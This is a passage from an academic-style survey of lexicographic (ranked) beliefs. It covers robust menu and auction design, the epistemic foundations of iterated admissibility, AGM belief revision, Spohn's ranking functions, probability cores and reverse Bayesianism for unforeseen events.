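The seller can't make more than $2 from the $2 buyer, so no menu guarantees more than $2. All three menus guarantee $2, so all three are robust. But each of the other two menus weakly dominates the menu with one product, so that menu isn't perfectly robust.

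The menu with two products is perfectly robust. It is best for a seller who lists the $2 buyer first, the $4 buyer second and the $3 buyer third. This seller withholds the middle product so that the $4 buyer will pay $12 for the best one. If quality 3 were on sale for $7, that buyer would pay at most $11 for the best product.

Only the menu with three products is properly robust. With it, the seller earns least from the $2 buyer, more from the $3 buyer and most from the $4 buyer, so the buyers must come in that order on the list. A seller with this list won't give up 50 cents on the $3 buyer to gain a dollar on the $4 buyer. The menu is also efficient, because every buyer gets the quality with the largest difference between value and cost.

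Kambhampati proves that this holds generally in the screening model, where a seller designs a menu for buyers with different tastes. Exactly one mechanism is properly robust. It is efficient, and it charges the highest prices compatible with efficiency. With more than two types of buyer, perfectly robust mechanisms can still give intermediate types much lower quality than is efficient.

An ordinary Bayesian seller often chooses an inefficient menu. In the example, a seller who thought the three buyers equally likely would offer nothing to the $2 buyer, quality 2 for $6 to the $3 buyer, and quality 4 for $14 to the $4 buyer. The average profit would be about $3.33, compared with $2.50 from the efficient menu. The cautious seller gives up this extra profit because earning it would lower profit in the worst case.

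Kambhampati obtains a similar result for single-item auctions. Properly robust auctions are efficient and raise as much revenue as efficiency allows. If several bidders tie for the highest bid, each must have an equal chance of winning, unless the tied bid is the highest possible.

The result changes for a firm that sells a public good, such as a bridge that everyone can use once it exists. Each person places either a high or a low value on the bridge, and building it is efficient if these values add up to at least the cost. If many people have high values, the firm would still build an efficient bridge if any one of them reported a low value. None of them would then pay more than the low price, so the firm can do badly when demand is strong.

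These cases then come early in the firm's list. To earn more in them, the firm lowers the chance of building the bridge when fewer people have high values, which gives people with high values a reason to pay more. As the population grows with the cost per person fixed, the firm has an appreciable chance of building the bridge only if nearly everyone has a high value. A properly robust designer is therefore efficient only when the cases that are bad for profit also have low demand.

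## Repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies

In equilibrium analysis, we take the players' expectations about each other as given, whereas in iterated admissibility we try to derive them from the players' rationality. We delete every player's weakly dominated strategies, then any that have become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and continue until no weakly dominated strategies remain. In each round we make all the deletions simultaneously because, as Keisler and Lee (2011) point out in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, the result can depend on their order.

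Consider this game, with payoffs in dollars (Ann's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 5 |

Up weakly dominates Down, so we delete Down. Against Up, Bob gets $1 from Left and nothing from Right, so we then delete Right. That leaves Up and Left, and each player gets $1.

Larry Samuelson showed in 1992 that this reasoning seems to undermine itself. Ann rejects Down because Bob might choose Right. But if she trusts Bob to follow the argument, she is certain that he will choose Left, which makes Up and Down equally good for her. Bob, in turn, chooses Left because he expects her to reject Down. He would prefer Right if he gave Down a probability above 1/6.

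The conflict is general. A strategy is admissible exactly when it is best under some distribution that gives every combination of the opponents' strategies positive probability. Trusting the opponents to be rational can require giving some of their strategies probability zero, and then no single distribution can meet both requirements.

A ranked list of beliefs can treat a strategy as possible while giving it no weight at the first level. Suppose Ann is certain of Left at her first level and of Right at her second. Up is then worth $1 at both levels, while Down is worth $1 at the first and nothing at the second, so she chooses Up. If Bob's list is "Up, then Down", Left is worth $1 to him at the first level and Right is worth nothing. He chooses Left, because the $5 appears only at his second level, which would matter only if the first level were tied.

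### Assuming that an opponent is rational

Ann trusts Bob, but she is not certain, in Savage's sense, that he is rational, because Right is not a null event for her. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore require only that she assume he is rational, meaning that she considers it infinitely more likely that he is rational than that he is not. When a disjoint list covers a finite set of states, a player assumes an event if every level up to some cut-off gives it probability 1 and every later level gives it probability 0.

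The six-state coin, whose three levels cover the faces, the edge and the marked spots, shows how assumption differs from other kinds of belief:

| Attitude | What it requires | "A face" | "A face or the sound edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Probability 1 at every level | no | no |
| Assumption | Probability 1 up to some level and 0 after it | yes | no |
| First-level belief | Probability 1 at the first level | yes | yes |
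| Strong belief | Probability 1 after any evidence that allows the event | yes | no |

The observer assumes "a face" but not the weaker claim "a face or the sound edge". Brandenburger and colleagues defend this feature, arguing that to consider the sound edge she must turn to her second level, which also allows the worn edge, and she has no reason to ignore the worn edge.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi introduced strong belief in 2002 for games played in stages, where a player's evidence is the moves they have seen. When players move simultaneously, they have no evidence before they choose, so strong belief in rationality rules out only strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a randomized one, does better whatever the opponents do. Neither Ann nor Bob has a strictly dominated strategy in the game above, so all four outcomes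 remain possible.

If rational players also avoid weakly dominated strategies, first-level belief has stronger implications. It leads to deleting weakly dominated strategies once, then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg proposed this procedure in 1990. In this game, it leaves Up and Left, because Right is strictly worse than Left once Down is deleted.

To separate first-level belief from assumption, we can return to the game that Siniscalchi used for his experimental design, in which Ann can stay out or come in. Treat each player as choosing a complete strategy in advance:

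| | Bob: B | Bob: S |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann: come in, B | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: come in, S | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

"Come in, S" gives Ann a payoff of at most 1, so staying out strictly dominates it, and we delete it. B now weakly dominates S for Bob, so we delete his S. Ann's best strategy is then to come in and play B, which gives her a payoff of 3.

First-level belief justifies only the first of these three deletions, because S is weakly but not strictly dominated for Bob. He can be certain at his first level that Ann will stay out, and put "come in, S" at his second. He then chooses S, and if Ann expects this, she stays out. To rule out this ordering, we need a reason for Bob to put "come in, B" ahead of "come in, S". He has that reason if he assumes that Ann is rational, provided that coming in and playing B could be rational for her.

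### Beliefs about beliefs

Whether a move is rational for Ann depends on what she believes, so Bob needs beliefs about her beliefs as well as her moves. Game theorists describe a player's beliefs by a type. In this theory, each of Ann's types has a list of distributions over pairs of a strategy and a type for Bob. Bob's types have similar lists about Ann, so each of her types describes her beliefs about his moves, her beliefs about his beliefs, and so on. A type structure specifies all the types the players might have and the list for each.

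A strategy-type pair is rational if the type's list rules nothing out and the strategy is best under that list. Suppose the structure contains only one type of Ann, who expects S from Bob at her first level and B at her second. Staying out is best for her, so both ways of coming in are irrational and Bob can rank them as he likes. If he ranks "come in, S" higher, he chooses S, as she expects. Ann then stays out even though both players are rational, each assumes the other is rational, and so on without end.

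Now add a type of Ann who expects B at her first level and S at her second. Coming in and playing B is rational for this type, but no type of Ann could rationally come in and play S. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must consider the pair of this new type and her rational strategy infinitely more likely than any pair in which Ann comes in and plays S, so he chooses B.

Strong belief leads to the same conclusion if Bob sees Ann come in before he chooses. He looks for a rational explanation of her move, and the only one is that she plans to play B. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, repeating this reasoning leads to the same outcomes as iterated admissibility in stage-by-stage games with almost any payoffs. The outcomes can differ when payoffs have special ties, as in many auctions and voting games.

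### What assumed rationality implies

Brandenburger and colleagues say that there is common assumption of rationality if each player is rational, assumes that the other is rational, assumes that the other is rational and assumes this in turn, and so on. Their first theorem describes the strategies that players can choose under this condition. They always form a self-admissible set, which contains some strategies for each player and meets three conditions:

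- Each strategy in the set is admissible in the whole game.
- Each is also admissible if the opponent uses only strategies in the set.
- If a strategy in the set always pays its player the same as some mixture, every strategy in that mixture also belongs to the set.

The last condition is needed because a belief that makes such a strategy best also makes every strategy in the mixture best, so an opponent who assumes rationality can't dismiss those other strategies as irrational.

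Conversely, for every self-admissible set, there is a type structure in which the strategies that players can choose under common assumption of rationality are exactly those in the set. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) lists three non-empty self-admissible sets for the game in which Ann can stay out. In one, she comes in and both players choose B, as in iterated admissibility. In another, she stays out and Bob chooses S. In the third, she stays out and Bob may choose either move.

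Common assumption of rationality therefore doesn't by itself imply iterated admissibility. Brandenburger and colleagues interpret a small type structure as the context of the game, such as a shared history that limits which beliefs the players consider possible. If everybody takes it for granted that Ann expects S, Bob has no reason to see her coming in as a sign that she will play B.

Their second theorem removes this context. A type structure is complete if it contains a type for every list that rules nothing out, and at least one type whose list rules something out. In any complete structure, players who satisfy rationality and m rounds of assumed rationality can choose exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of elimination. Three rounds were enough for the game in which Ann can stay out, so m = 2, which means that Ann must be rational, assume that Bob is rational, and assume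 that Bob is rational and assumes that she is rational.

If a strategy survives m + 1 rounds, then for each k from 0 to m it is best under some distribution that gives positive probability to each of the opponent's strategies that survive k rounds, and to no others. At k = 0, these are all of the opponent's strategies. The strategy is therefore also best under the list that orders these distributions from k = m down to k = 0. Completeness guarantees that some type holds such a list and assumes each lower degree of rationality.

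Brandenburger and colleagues defend the requirement that some type rules something out. They argue that if Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob rules something out. An example from Battigalli shows that this can matter. Bob can choose left, centre or right. He would never rationally choose left, and he is always indifferent between centre and right. One of Ann's moves is best for her only if she thinks that centre and right each have probability 1/2, or if she gives positive probability to both left and right.

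Suppose she assumes that Bob is rational and makes this move. The first level that allows "left" must then also allow "right". This level comes after the ones that cover a rational Bob, so he must be choosing "right" irrationally here. Since "right" is as good for him as any other move, his only possible mistake is having ruled something out.

### Running out of levels

The third theorem is an impossibility result about complete type structures that are also continuous, meaning roughly that similar types have similar beliefs. If at least one player's own choice ever affects that player's payoff, no state in such a structure satisfies common assumption of rationality. For every finite number of rounds, however, some state satisfies that many rounds of assumption.

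The six-state coin shows why. The observer's list has three levels, so she can assume only three events: "a face", "a face or the edge", and "anything". Each smaller event needs an earlier cut-off in the list, and three levels allow only three cut-offs.

Ann has the same problem with the series "Bob is rational", "Bob is rational and assumes that Ann is rational", and so on. In a complete structure each event is smaller than the one before, because some of Bob's types meet the earlier requirements but not the next. If each event needs an earlier cut-off than the one before, the cut-off eventually reaches Ann's first level and can't move any earlier. The structure with only one type of Ann avoided this problem because the events stopped shrinking immediately.

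With infinitely many types, however, an event can shrink without a new cut-off. Suppose a dart lands on a line, and someone with a one-level list spreads probability evenly along it. For any endless sequence of points on the line, the claims "it missed the first point", "it missed the first two points", and so on all have probability 1. On infinite sets, assumption also requires every "part" of the event to have positive probability at some level. If only stretches of the line count as parts, this person assumes all the claims at once.

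Now suppose each chosen point also counts as a part. To assume the first claim, she must consider the first point infinitely less likely than the second. To assume the second, she must consider the second point infinitely less likely than the third, and so on. She would need an endless series of ever earlier levels, as in the lottery where each ticket was infinitely more probable than the one before.

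In a complete and continuous structure, each step in Ann's series excludes some types that she cannot ignore. Completeness ensures that some types fail the next requirement, and continuity ensures that, for some of these, all sufficiently similar types fail it too. Ann has to put the excluded types on later levels than the types that pass, so each step requires another level.

Infinitely long lists would probably not help if they have a first level and no endless descending sequence of levels. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that the intuition behind the theorem depends only on a player having a primary hypothesis, a secondary one, and so on. They leave open what would happen without this order.

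The theorem matters little for a prediction in one particular game, because every finite game needs only finitely many rounds and the second theorem covers them. But the number of rounds varies from game to game, so no fixed number justifies iterated admissibility in all of them. Common assumption of rationality was the natural candidate for a condition that would.

### Which possibilities must a cautious player cover?

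Keisler and Lee keep the definition of assumption but drop continuity. They prove that every finite game has a complete type structure in which common assumption of rationality is possible. In any such structure, the strategies players can choose under this condition are exactly the iteratively admissible ones. As in the version of the dart example where only stretches of the line counted, the events in Ann's series can keep shrinking, but after finitely many steps they no longer lose a part that counts, so one level can serve for all the remaining steps.

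Giving up continuity does not exclude any of the players' possible beliefs, because Keisler and Lee prove that every complete structure, including theirs, has the same types and beliefs as some continuous one. The continuous version differs only in counting more sets of types as parts. A list that ruled nothing out in the original can therefore fail to cover everything in the continuous version, which makes rationality and assumption harder to achieve. Keisler and Lee conclude that common assumption fails in continuous structures because the players are too cautious about assuming things, not because they know too little about each other.

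This explains the impossibility, but it makes the answer depend on something rather remote from the players' reasoning. Two type structures can describe exactly the same beliefs, even though in one of them Ann assumes that Bob is rational and in the other she does not. Catonini and De Vito make a related objection to any definition of caution that covers types as well as strategies, because such a definition depends on details of the type structure unrelated to the beliefs the structure describes.

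Keisler and Lee's first construction also depends on the game. A structure that allows common assumption of rationality in one game may not allow it in another game with the same strategies. They therefore build a larger structure in which nature first chooses the game. For each game, the states in which the players have common knowledge of that game form a complete structure that allows common assumption of rationality.

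Dekel and colleagues drop the requirement that a list's levels be disjoint, and all three theorems still hold, including the impossibility. They define assumption by their test for overlapping lists, which lets later levels give the event positive probability again if they break no ties within it.

Their change does remove an inconsistency in the original theory. Brandenburger and colleagues required each player's list to be disjoint over pairs of strategies and types, but such a list can overlap when we look only at the strategies, as with the two coordinating players earlier. The original theory therefore already relied on players whose beliefs about strategies overlap.

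Dekel and colleagues also try weaker versions of assumption. In one, Ann must prefer f to g whenever f weakly dominates g within the event, whatever the two acts yield elsewhere. With finitely many states, this requires only that the levels up to some cut-off give the event probability 1 and cover all of it, with no restriction on later levels. In the coin example, the three levels were "heads or tails, equally likely", "edge" and "tails". The coin's owner assumes "heads or tails" in this weaker sense but not in the original one. The impossibility theorem holds even for the weaker versions, so the restrictions on later levels can't be the cause.

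Catonini and De Vito change what the earlier levels must cover. They call a type cautious if its list gives every strategy of the opponents positive probability at some level, whether or not it covers all their types. A player cautiously believes an event if her list has a cut-off that meets two conditions:

- Every level up to the cut-off gives the event probability 1.
- For every strategy the opponents might use if the event is true, one of these levels gives positive probability to their using it while the event is true.

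This avoids the problem because a finite game has only finitely many strategies. Suppose one event lies inside another and both allow the same strategies for the opponents. If Ann cautiously believes the smaller event, she also cautiously believes the larger one at the same level. She needs an earlier cut-off only when a further round of reasoning excludes another strategy, which can happen only finitely many times. After that, further rounds can exclude more of Bob's types without using up her list.

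Catonini and De Vito prove that common cautious belief in cautious rationality is possible in the universal type structure, which contains every coherent series of beliefs about beliefs. They also prove that this belief leads to exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. The universal structure is both complete and continuous, so the result covers a case where the 2008 theorem rules out common assumption. They report that Yang (2015) solved the same problem with "weak assumption", which keeps the older definition of "infinitely more likely" but requires players to cover only the parts of an event that matter for payoffs. Comparing these results with those of Dekel and colleagues suggests that common assumption is impossible there because it requires players to cover every kind of opponent, and not just every move.

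Dropping this demand seems reasonable because Ann's payoff depends on what Bob does, not on why he does it. She can be careful about his moves without giving positive probability to every possible pattern of thought behind them. Catonini and De Vito also show that their result still holds when caution is common knowledge in a strong sense, meaning that everyone is certain at every level that all players are cautious, certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on. In some games, such as Battigalli's example, the theories based on assumption require players to consider it possible that others are not cautious.

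The result does not extend to every complete structure. For any finite game in which each player has at least two strategies, Catonini and De Vito construct a complete and continuous structure where common cautious belief in rationality fails at every state. Completeness guarantees that any finite number of rounds is possible, but not that a single type meets the requirements of every round. Their positive theorem requires a structure that includes all the series of beliefs found in finite type structures, as the universal one does.

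### When all a player knows is that others are rational

Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, do not use rich type structures. In an earlier theory, they required a player at each level of rationality to know that the others are rational at the level below, and nothing else about what they will do. She then gives positive probability to exactly the strategies consistent with what she knows.

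This did not resolve Samuelson's puzzle. At a high enough level of rationality, all Ann knows about Bob's move is that he will choose Left, so Up and Down are equally good for her. The earlier theory excluded Down only because it also required her to play a strategy consistent with the lower levels of rationality. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the theory assumed this requirement without explaining it.

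In the new theory, Ann also has what they call a "plan of retreat". A player is rational at level k + 1 if she plays a best reply and all she knows is that the others are rational at level k, but if they are not, that they are rational at level k − 1, and so on down to level 0, which requires nothing. For level 3 in Ann's game, this gives a list of the following kind:

1. Bob is rational at level 2, so he chooses Left.
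2. If not, he is rational at level 1. He may then choose either move, because all he knows is that Ann could choose Up or Down.
3. If not even that is true, he may do anything.

Ann's moves tie at the first step, and the second step favours Up. Halpern and Pass prove that, in every finite game, the strategies that players can choose at level k are exactly those that survive k rounds of elimination. Finite structures are enough for this result.

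They then replace the list with an ordinary probability distribution. Ann is now almost certain that Bob is rational at the highest level. If she learned that he was not, she would be almost certain that he was rational at the next level down, and so on. At each step, she gives every strategy consistent with that level at least some small probability. For every finite game, suitable thresholds for "almost" and "small" again give exactly the strategies that survive k rounds.

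For example, if Ann gives Right a probability of 1%, Up is worth $1 to her and Down 99 cents. Bob chooses Left as long as he gives Down a probability below 1/6. So Samuelson's puzzle can be solved in a given game without ranked beliefs, but how certain the players must be depends on the payoffs. If "Down, Right" paid Bob $500 instead of $5, he would have to give Down a probability below 1/501. With the list "Up, then Down", he chooses Left however large that payoff is.

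Halpern and Pass give up the idea of rationality common to all levels. If at least two players have a weakly dominated strategy, nobody can be rational at two different positive levels at once. At level 1, a player takes every strategy of the others seriously from the start, while at a higher level she takes the dominated ones seriously only after her first belief has failed. Under common cautious belief, by contrast, players can meet the requirements for every level. The difference doesn't matter for any particular game, because some finite level is high enough to complete the elimination.

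### Tie-breaking sets and a different elimination

*Admissibility and Event-Rationality* (Barelli and Galanis, 2013) also uses ordinary probabilities but changes how players break ties. Each player has one distribution and a list of sets of the opponents' strategies. She uses these sets to choose between strategies that have the same expected payoff under her distribution. Ann can be certain of Left and still use the set "Left or Right" to reject Down.

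If the players have common belief in this kind of rationality, they choose strategies that survive Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure, which has a single round of weak dominance. To obtain iterated admissibility, Barelli and Galanis replace ordinary belief with a stronger notion, validated belief. Both conditions are possible in type structures that are complete, continuous and compact. Compactness is a further technical requirement, and Catonini and De Vito show that complete and continuous structures built from ranked lists can never meet it. This theory keeps complete certainty, caution and ordinary probability, but gives up a single account of belief that covers both the main judgement and the ties. The sets contain no probabilities, so we can't infer from them how likely Ann would think each of Bob's moves was if he surprised her.

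Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019), in *Comprehensive Rationalizability*, keep common cautious belief in rationality and a universal type structure but give up iterated admissibility. Their elimination procedure is in general neither stricter nor more permissive than iterated admissibility, though the two give the same result in many economic applications. The other theorists look for beliefs that would justify iterated admissibility, whereas Heifetz and colleagues start with what cautious players would believe about each other and accept the strategies that follow.

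## Belief revision, the source of the order and unforeseen events

Most people who watch a coin toss believe that the coin will land on a face, without attaching a probability to that belief. Philosophers and computer scientists have theories of how such yes-or-no beliefs should change after a surprise, and these theories also rely on a ranking.

### Nested sets of worlds

The dominant theory of belief revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To revise her beliefs, she adds a new sentence and removes enough old ones to stay consistent. The AGM postulates require her, for example, to keep all her old beliefs if the new sentence doesn't contradict them.

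*Dynamics of Beliefs* states the main theorem in terms of worlds, which correspond to our states. A way of revising beliefs satisfies the postulates if and only if it comes from a ranking of worlds by plausibility, possibly with ties. After any news, the person believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the news. The idea goes back to Grove, who used a system of nested spheres.

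For the six-state coin, the innermost sphere contains heads and tails, the next adds the two parts of the edge, and the outermost adds the two marked spots. If the observer learns that the coin is on the worn edge or a marked spot, she looks for the smallest sphere that contains one of these worlds, which is the second. The only world in it that fits what she learned is the worn edge, so she believes the coin is there, as she did under the ordered-surprises rule.

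The two theories agree in general if "believes" means "gives probability 1". In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) prove that a person with a full set of conditional probabilities satisfies all the AGM postulates. They also study people with imprecise probabilities, who can violate the two postulates that require them simply to add consistent news to their old beliefs, because learning something can make their probabilities less precise.

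Besides the order of the spheres, a list specifies the probabilities within each one. Suppose one observer gives the sound part of the edge probability 7/8 and the worn part 1/8, and another gives them 1/2 each. They have the same spheres, so they hold the same yes-or-no beliefs after any news. But once the coin is on its edge, the first prefers a bet that pays $1 on the sound part to one that pays $2 on the worn part, and the second has the opposite preference.

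### Probability cores

The usual reason for requiring probability 1 for belief is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a person believes anything with a probability above 0.99. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, she believes of each ticket that it will lose, but she also believes that one of them will win, and these beliefs can't all be true.

In *Belief and probability*, Arló-Costa and Pedersen (2012) argue that probability 1 is not enough for what they call full belief. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that heads eventually comes up is 1, but a person may still think it possible that it never does.

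They separate the two attitudes with conditional probabilities. A set of states K is a core if, for every non-empty event A inside K and every event B outside it,

P(B | A or B) = 0

Anything inside a core is infinitely more probable than anything outside it. The cores of the six-state coin are the three spheres. "Heads" alone is not a core, because tails has probability 1/2 given "heads or tails". Cores are nested. A person expects whatever is true throughout the smallest core and fully believes whatever is true throughout the largest.

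When someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the smallest core contains every finite number of tosses. If she can coherently suppose that heads never comes up, a larger core includes that outcome too, so she expects heads but doesn't fully believe that it will come up. If she finds the supposition absurd, there is no larger core and she fully believes that heads will come up. Her ordinary probabilities are the same in both cases. In the fair lottery, the only core contains all the tickets, so she believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about whether any particular ticket will.

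Arló-Costa and Pedersen also connect cores with choice when there are finitely many events. Their central axiom requires a person to prefer f to g if f is never worse and sometimes better within some core, whatever the two acts yield outside it. She satisfies this axiom and conditions much like those of expected utility if and only if she ranks acts lexicographically by a disjoint list, comparing their expected values on the smallest core, then on the states that the next core adds, and so on.

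The axiom already contains most of the theorem's conclusion, because it requires an agent to accept any loss if the coin lands on its edge in exchange for an extra cent if it lands heads. Someone could revise her beliefs as the AGM model requires and still refuse this bet, since the model doesn't restrict which bets she accepts.

The theorem also shows how one person can break ties and still assign conditional probabilities of zero. De Finetti defined the probability of A given E as the fair price of a $1 bet on A that is called off if E doesn't happen. Someone who breaks ties has no fair price for a bet that a coin will land on its edge, because she would take the bet for nothing but wouldn't pay even a fraction of a cent for it. Arló-Costa and Pedersen therefore also call the bet off in every state except the most plausible ones that fit E. Before the toss, these states are heads and tails.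 The bet on the edge pays nothing in either, so its fair price is zero.

### Measuring disbelief by a number

The AGM postulates determine what a person believes after one surprise but not her new ranking of worlds, so they do little to restrict what she believes after a second. A list restricts those later beliefs more, because conditioning it on the first piece of news leaves an order to use for the second. This works only if she accepts each piece of news as certain and no two pieces contradict each other. If she hears that the coin is on its edge and then that it is on a face, no state fits both reports, so she cannot condition on the second.

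Spohn designed ranking functions in the 1980s to solve the problem of repeated revision. As Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, explains, a ranking function κ measures how strongly a person disbelieves each possibility. At least one world has rank 0, which means that she doesn't disbelieve it at all. For events,

κ(A) = the lowest rank of any world in A

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

An agent believes A if "not A" has a rank above zero. Evidence of strength x for A lowers the rank of every world in A by x relative to the worlds outside A. We then shift all the ranks so that the lowest is again 0.

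Suppose that two observers can't see the coin and consider three worlds: it is on a face, on its edge or on a marked spot. Several independent witnesses report that it is not on a face, and each report has strength 1. The observers' ranks change as follows:

| Reports so far | First observer: face, edge, spot | Second observer: face, edge, spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 5 | 0, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 3, 4 |
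| 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

The first observer suspends judgement between a face and the edge after two reports, and believes the coin is on its edge after three. The second observer still believes the coin is on a face, and would need five reports to change her mind.

Both observers started with the same order, so they would have the same list, with one world on each level. We can't tell from that list why three reports convince one of them but not the other, or what a single report in favour of the marked spot would do. A report of strength 2 leaves the first observer's order unchanged but moves the spot ahead of the edge for the second. If they then learn for certain that the coin is not on a face, the first believes it is on its edge and the second believes it is on the marked spot.

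A list can also reproduce the first observer's changes of mind if its states include the reports. She could put "on its edge, with one true report" on a later level than "on a face, with one false report", but put "on a face, with three false reports" on a later level than "on its edge, with three true reports". However, she has to rank every combination of reports in advance, whereas a ranking function requires only the starting ranks and the strength of each report.

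Numerical ranks also let her undo a change. If a witness withdraws a report, equally strong evidence in the opposite direction restores her old ranks. The order in which she receives reports doesn't matter. She can also stop believing something without adopting a new belief, which the AGM literature calls contraction. To give up the belief that the coin is on a face, she moves the best world outside that event to rank 0.

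*Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007) explains what a numerical rank, such as 5, means. It argues that we can recover a person's ranks, up to a choice of unit, from the beliefs she would keep after giving up others in turn.

1. She gives up the belief that w1 or w2 is the case. The ranks of w3 and w4 fall by 3, so the four ranks become 0, 2, 0 and 5.
2. She gives up the belief that w1 or w3 is the case. The ranks of w2 and w4 fall by 2, so the four ranks become 0, 0, 0 and 3.

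She now disbelieves only w4, so we can tell from her yes-or-no beliefs alone that the gap between w3 and w4 was larger than the gap between w1 and w2. With enough comparisons of this kind, we can determine the ratios between all the gaps.

The strength of each piece of evidence is harder to determine. Spohn's example is the claim that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle, which someone might read in a tabloid, read in *Nature* or confirm by seeing the tigers. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, treats the strength as a free parameter of each learning experience. The theory describes how pieces of evidence combine once they have strengths, but doesn't determine how much a tabloid article should count.

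A ranking function also lacks the probabilities that a list has within each level. The first observer can't use one to express that the sound part of the edge is seven times as probable as the worn part. Spohn addresses this by attaching an ordinary probability distribution to each rank, which in effect produces a ranked list with numerical distances between its levels.

Spohn nevertheless resists treating belief as probability 1, since few people would bet their lives on everything they believe. The same objection applies to people who use lower-ranked hypotheses only to break ties, since they would accept such a bet to gain a cent. Someone with a ranking function can refuse these bets, but only because ranks alone don't determine any bets.

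### What puts one hypothesis above another

The axioms for lists let us derive a person's order from her choices, just as Savage's axioms let us derive a prior. They don't determine which order is reasonable. An observer can satisfy all the axioms for lists even if she is certain that the coin will land on a marked spot and puts heads and tails on her last level.

Putting more plausible hypotheses first explains the order only if something supports the judgements of plausibility. Arló-Costa and Pedersen interpret cores as a person's judgements of relative plausibility among events with probability zero. Spohn accepts that what counts as a reason for what depends entirely on a person's own ranks, and Kern-Isberner and colleagues call the search for a more objective standard a "very open issue".

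Experience can sometimes correct the ranks. Spohn considers an endless series of trials with two possible outcomes. Suppose a person rules out no sequence completely, ignores the order of the outcomes, and never counts an outcome as evidence against its repetition. If a deterministic law governs the trials, her ranks converge on it, whatever they were at the start. This result is reassuring for laws of nature but helps little with a single surprise, such as an opponent's unexpected move in a game played once.

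Simplicity is another candidate. Lindley advised working with a simple model and being ready to drop it, which suggests putting simpler hypotheses on earlier levels. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue", but in a language with basic words for "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date. *Ranks for the Riddle. Spohn Conditionalization and Goodman's Paradox* concludes that ranking theory can accommodate a solution to Goodman's riddle but can't properly explain the conditional ranks the solution requires.

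In game theory, the order often comes from how quickly different small mistakes become rarer. But we then have to justify these rates instead of the order. Myerson's condition justifies them only for players who try harder to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoffs more.

Equilibrium reasoning fixes a player's first level, and if she assumes that the others are rational, she puts their rational moves before their irrational ones. The irrational moves remain unordered, and many games have several equilibria. It also seems doubtful that a player should rely on equilibrium reasoning for her second level, since she needs that level only when somebody has departed from the equilibrium.

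None of these answers determines a whole list. Bayesians face a similar question about their priors, but two Bayesians who start with different positive probabilities usually move closer together as evidence accumulates. With an ordered list, even a thousand heads in a row can leave the first level in place, so an arbitrary order matters more than an arbitrary prior.

### Events that nobody thought of

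The coin could also roll down a drain. If the observer has never thought of this, she has no state for it, not even one with probability zero, so no level covers it and no act assigns it an outcome. She could put a catch-all state called "something else" on her last level, but if the coin then rolled down the drain, she would be certain only of "something else" and would have no opinion about whether she could get the coin back.

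Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness*, describe how a person's beliefs might change when she discovers a new possibility. They build the states from the available acts and the consequences she knows about, so that each state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences there are four states, and a third consequence makes nine.

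Suppose a doctor can choose between treatments A and B, and knows that each may cure the patient or fail. She then discovers that either treatment can cause a rash, which we treat as a third consequence. If she gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2, her beliefs change as follows:

| What A and B would do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| both cure | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| A cures, B fails | 0.3 | 0.24 |
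| A fails, B cures | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| both fail | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| at least one causes a rash | not a state | 0.20 |

Every old probability shrinks by a fifth, so the ratios between them stay the same. Bayes' rule also keeps the ratios between the states that remain, but it removes states instead of adding them, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule reverse Bayesianism. Their rule follows from two main assumptions about her choices, in addition to expected utility before and after the discovery. The discovery must not change her ranking of lotteries over the old consequences, or her ranking of two acts that differ only in the old states.

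A new treatment C instead splits each of the original four states in two, depending on whether C would cure the patient or fail. The probabilities of the two halves of "both cure" must still add up to 0.4, and the halves of each other state must add up to that state's original probability.

Sometimes a person knows of an act and a consequence but thinks the act can't lead to the consequence. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, and nobody had made the connection. When people discover such a link, a state that was null gets positive probability, and the probabilities of the other states fall by the same proportion.

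Suppose an observer gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, then sees a film of another coin landing on its edge. Under the ordered-surprises rule, she has no reason to move to μ1, because the film doesn't exclude heads or tails for her own coin. Under reverse Bayesianism, she might now give heads and tails 0.45 each and the edge 0.1, but that rule doesn't determine the 0.1 or how to divide it between the two parts of the edge. If she already had a ranked list, she could use μ1 to divide it, giving 0.0875 to the sound part and 0.0125 to the worn part.

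Karni and Vierø reply that leaving the new probability open is no worse than what Bayesians do, since Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. This seems fair, but their theory still gives little guidance about the new event, which is what the doctor most needs to know about.

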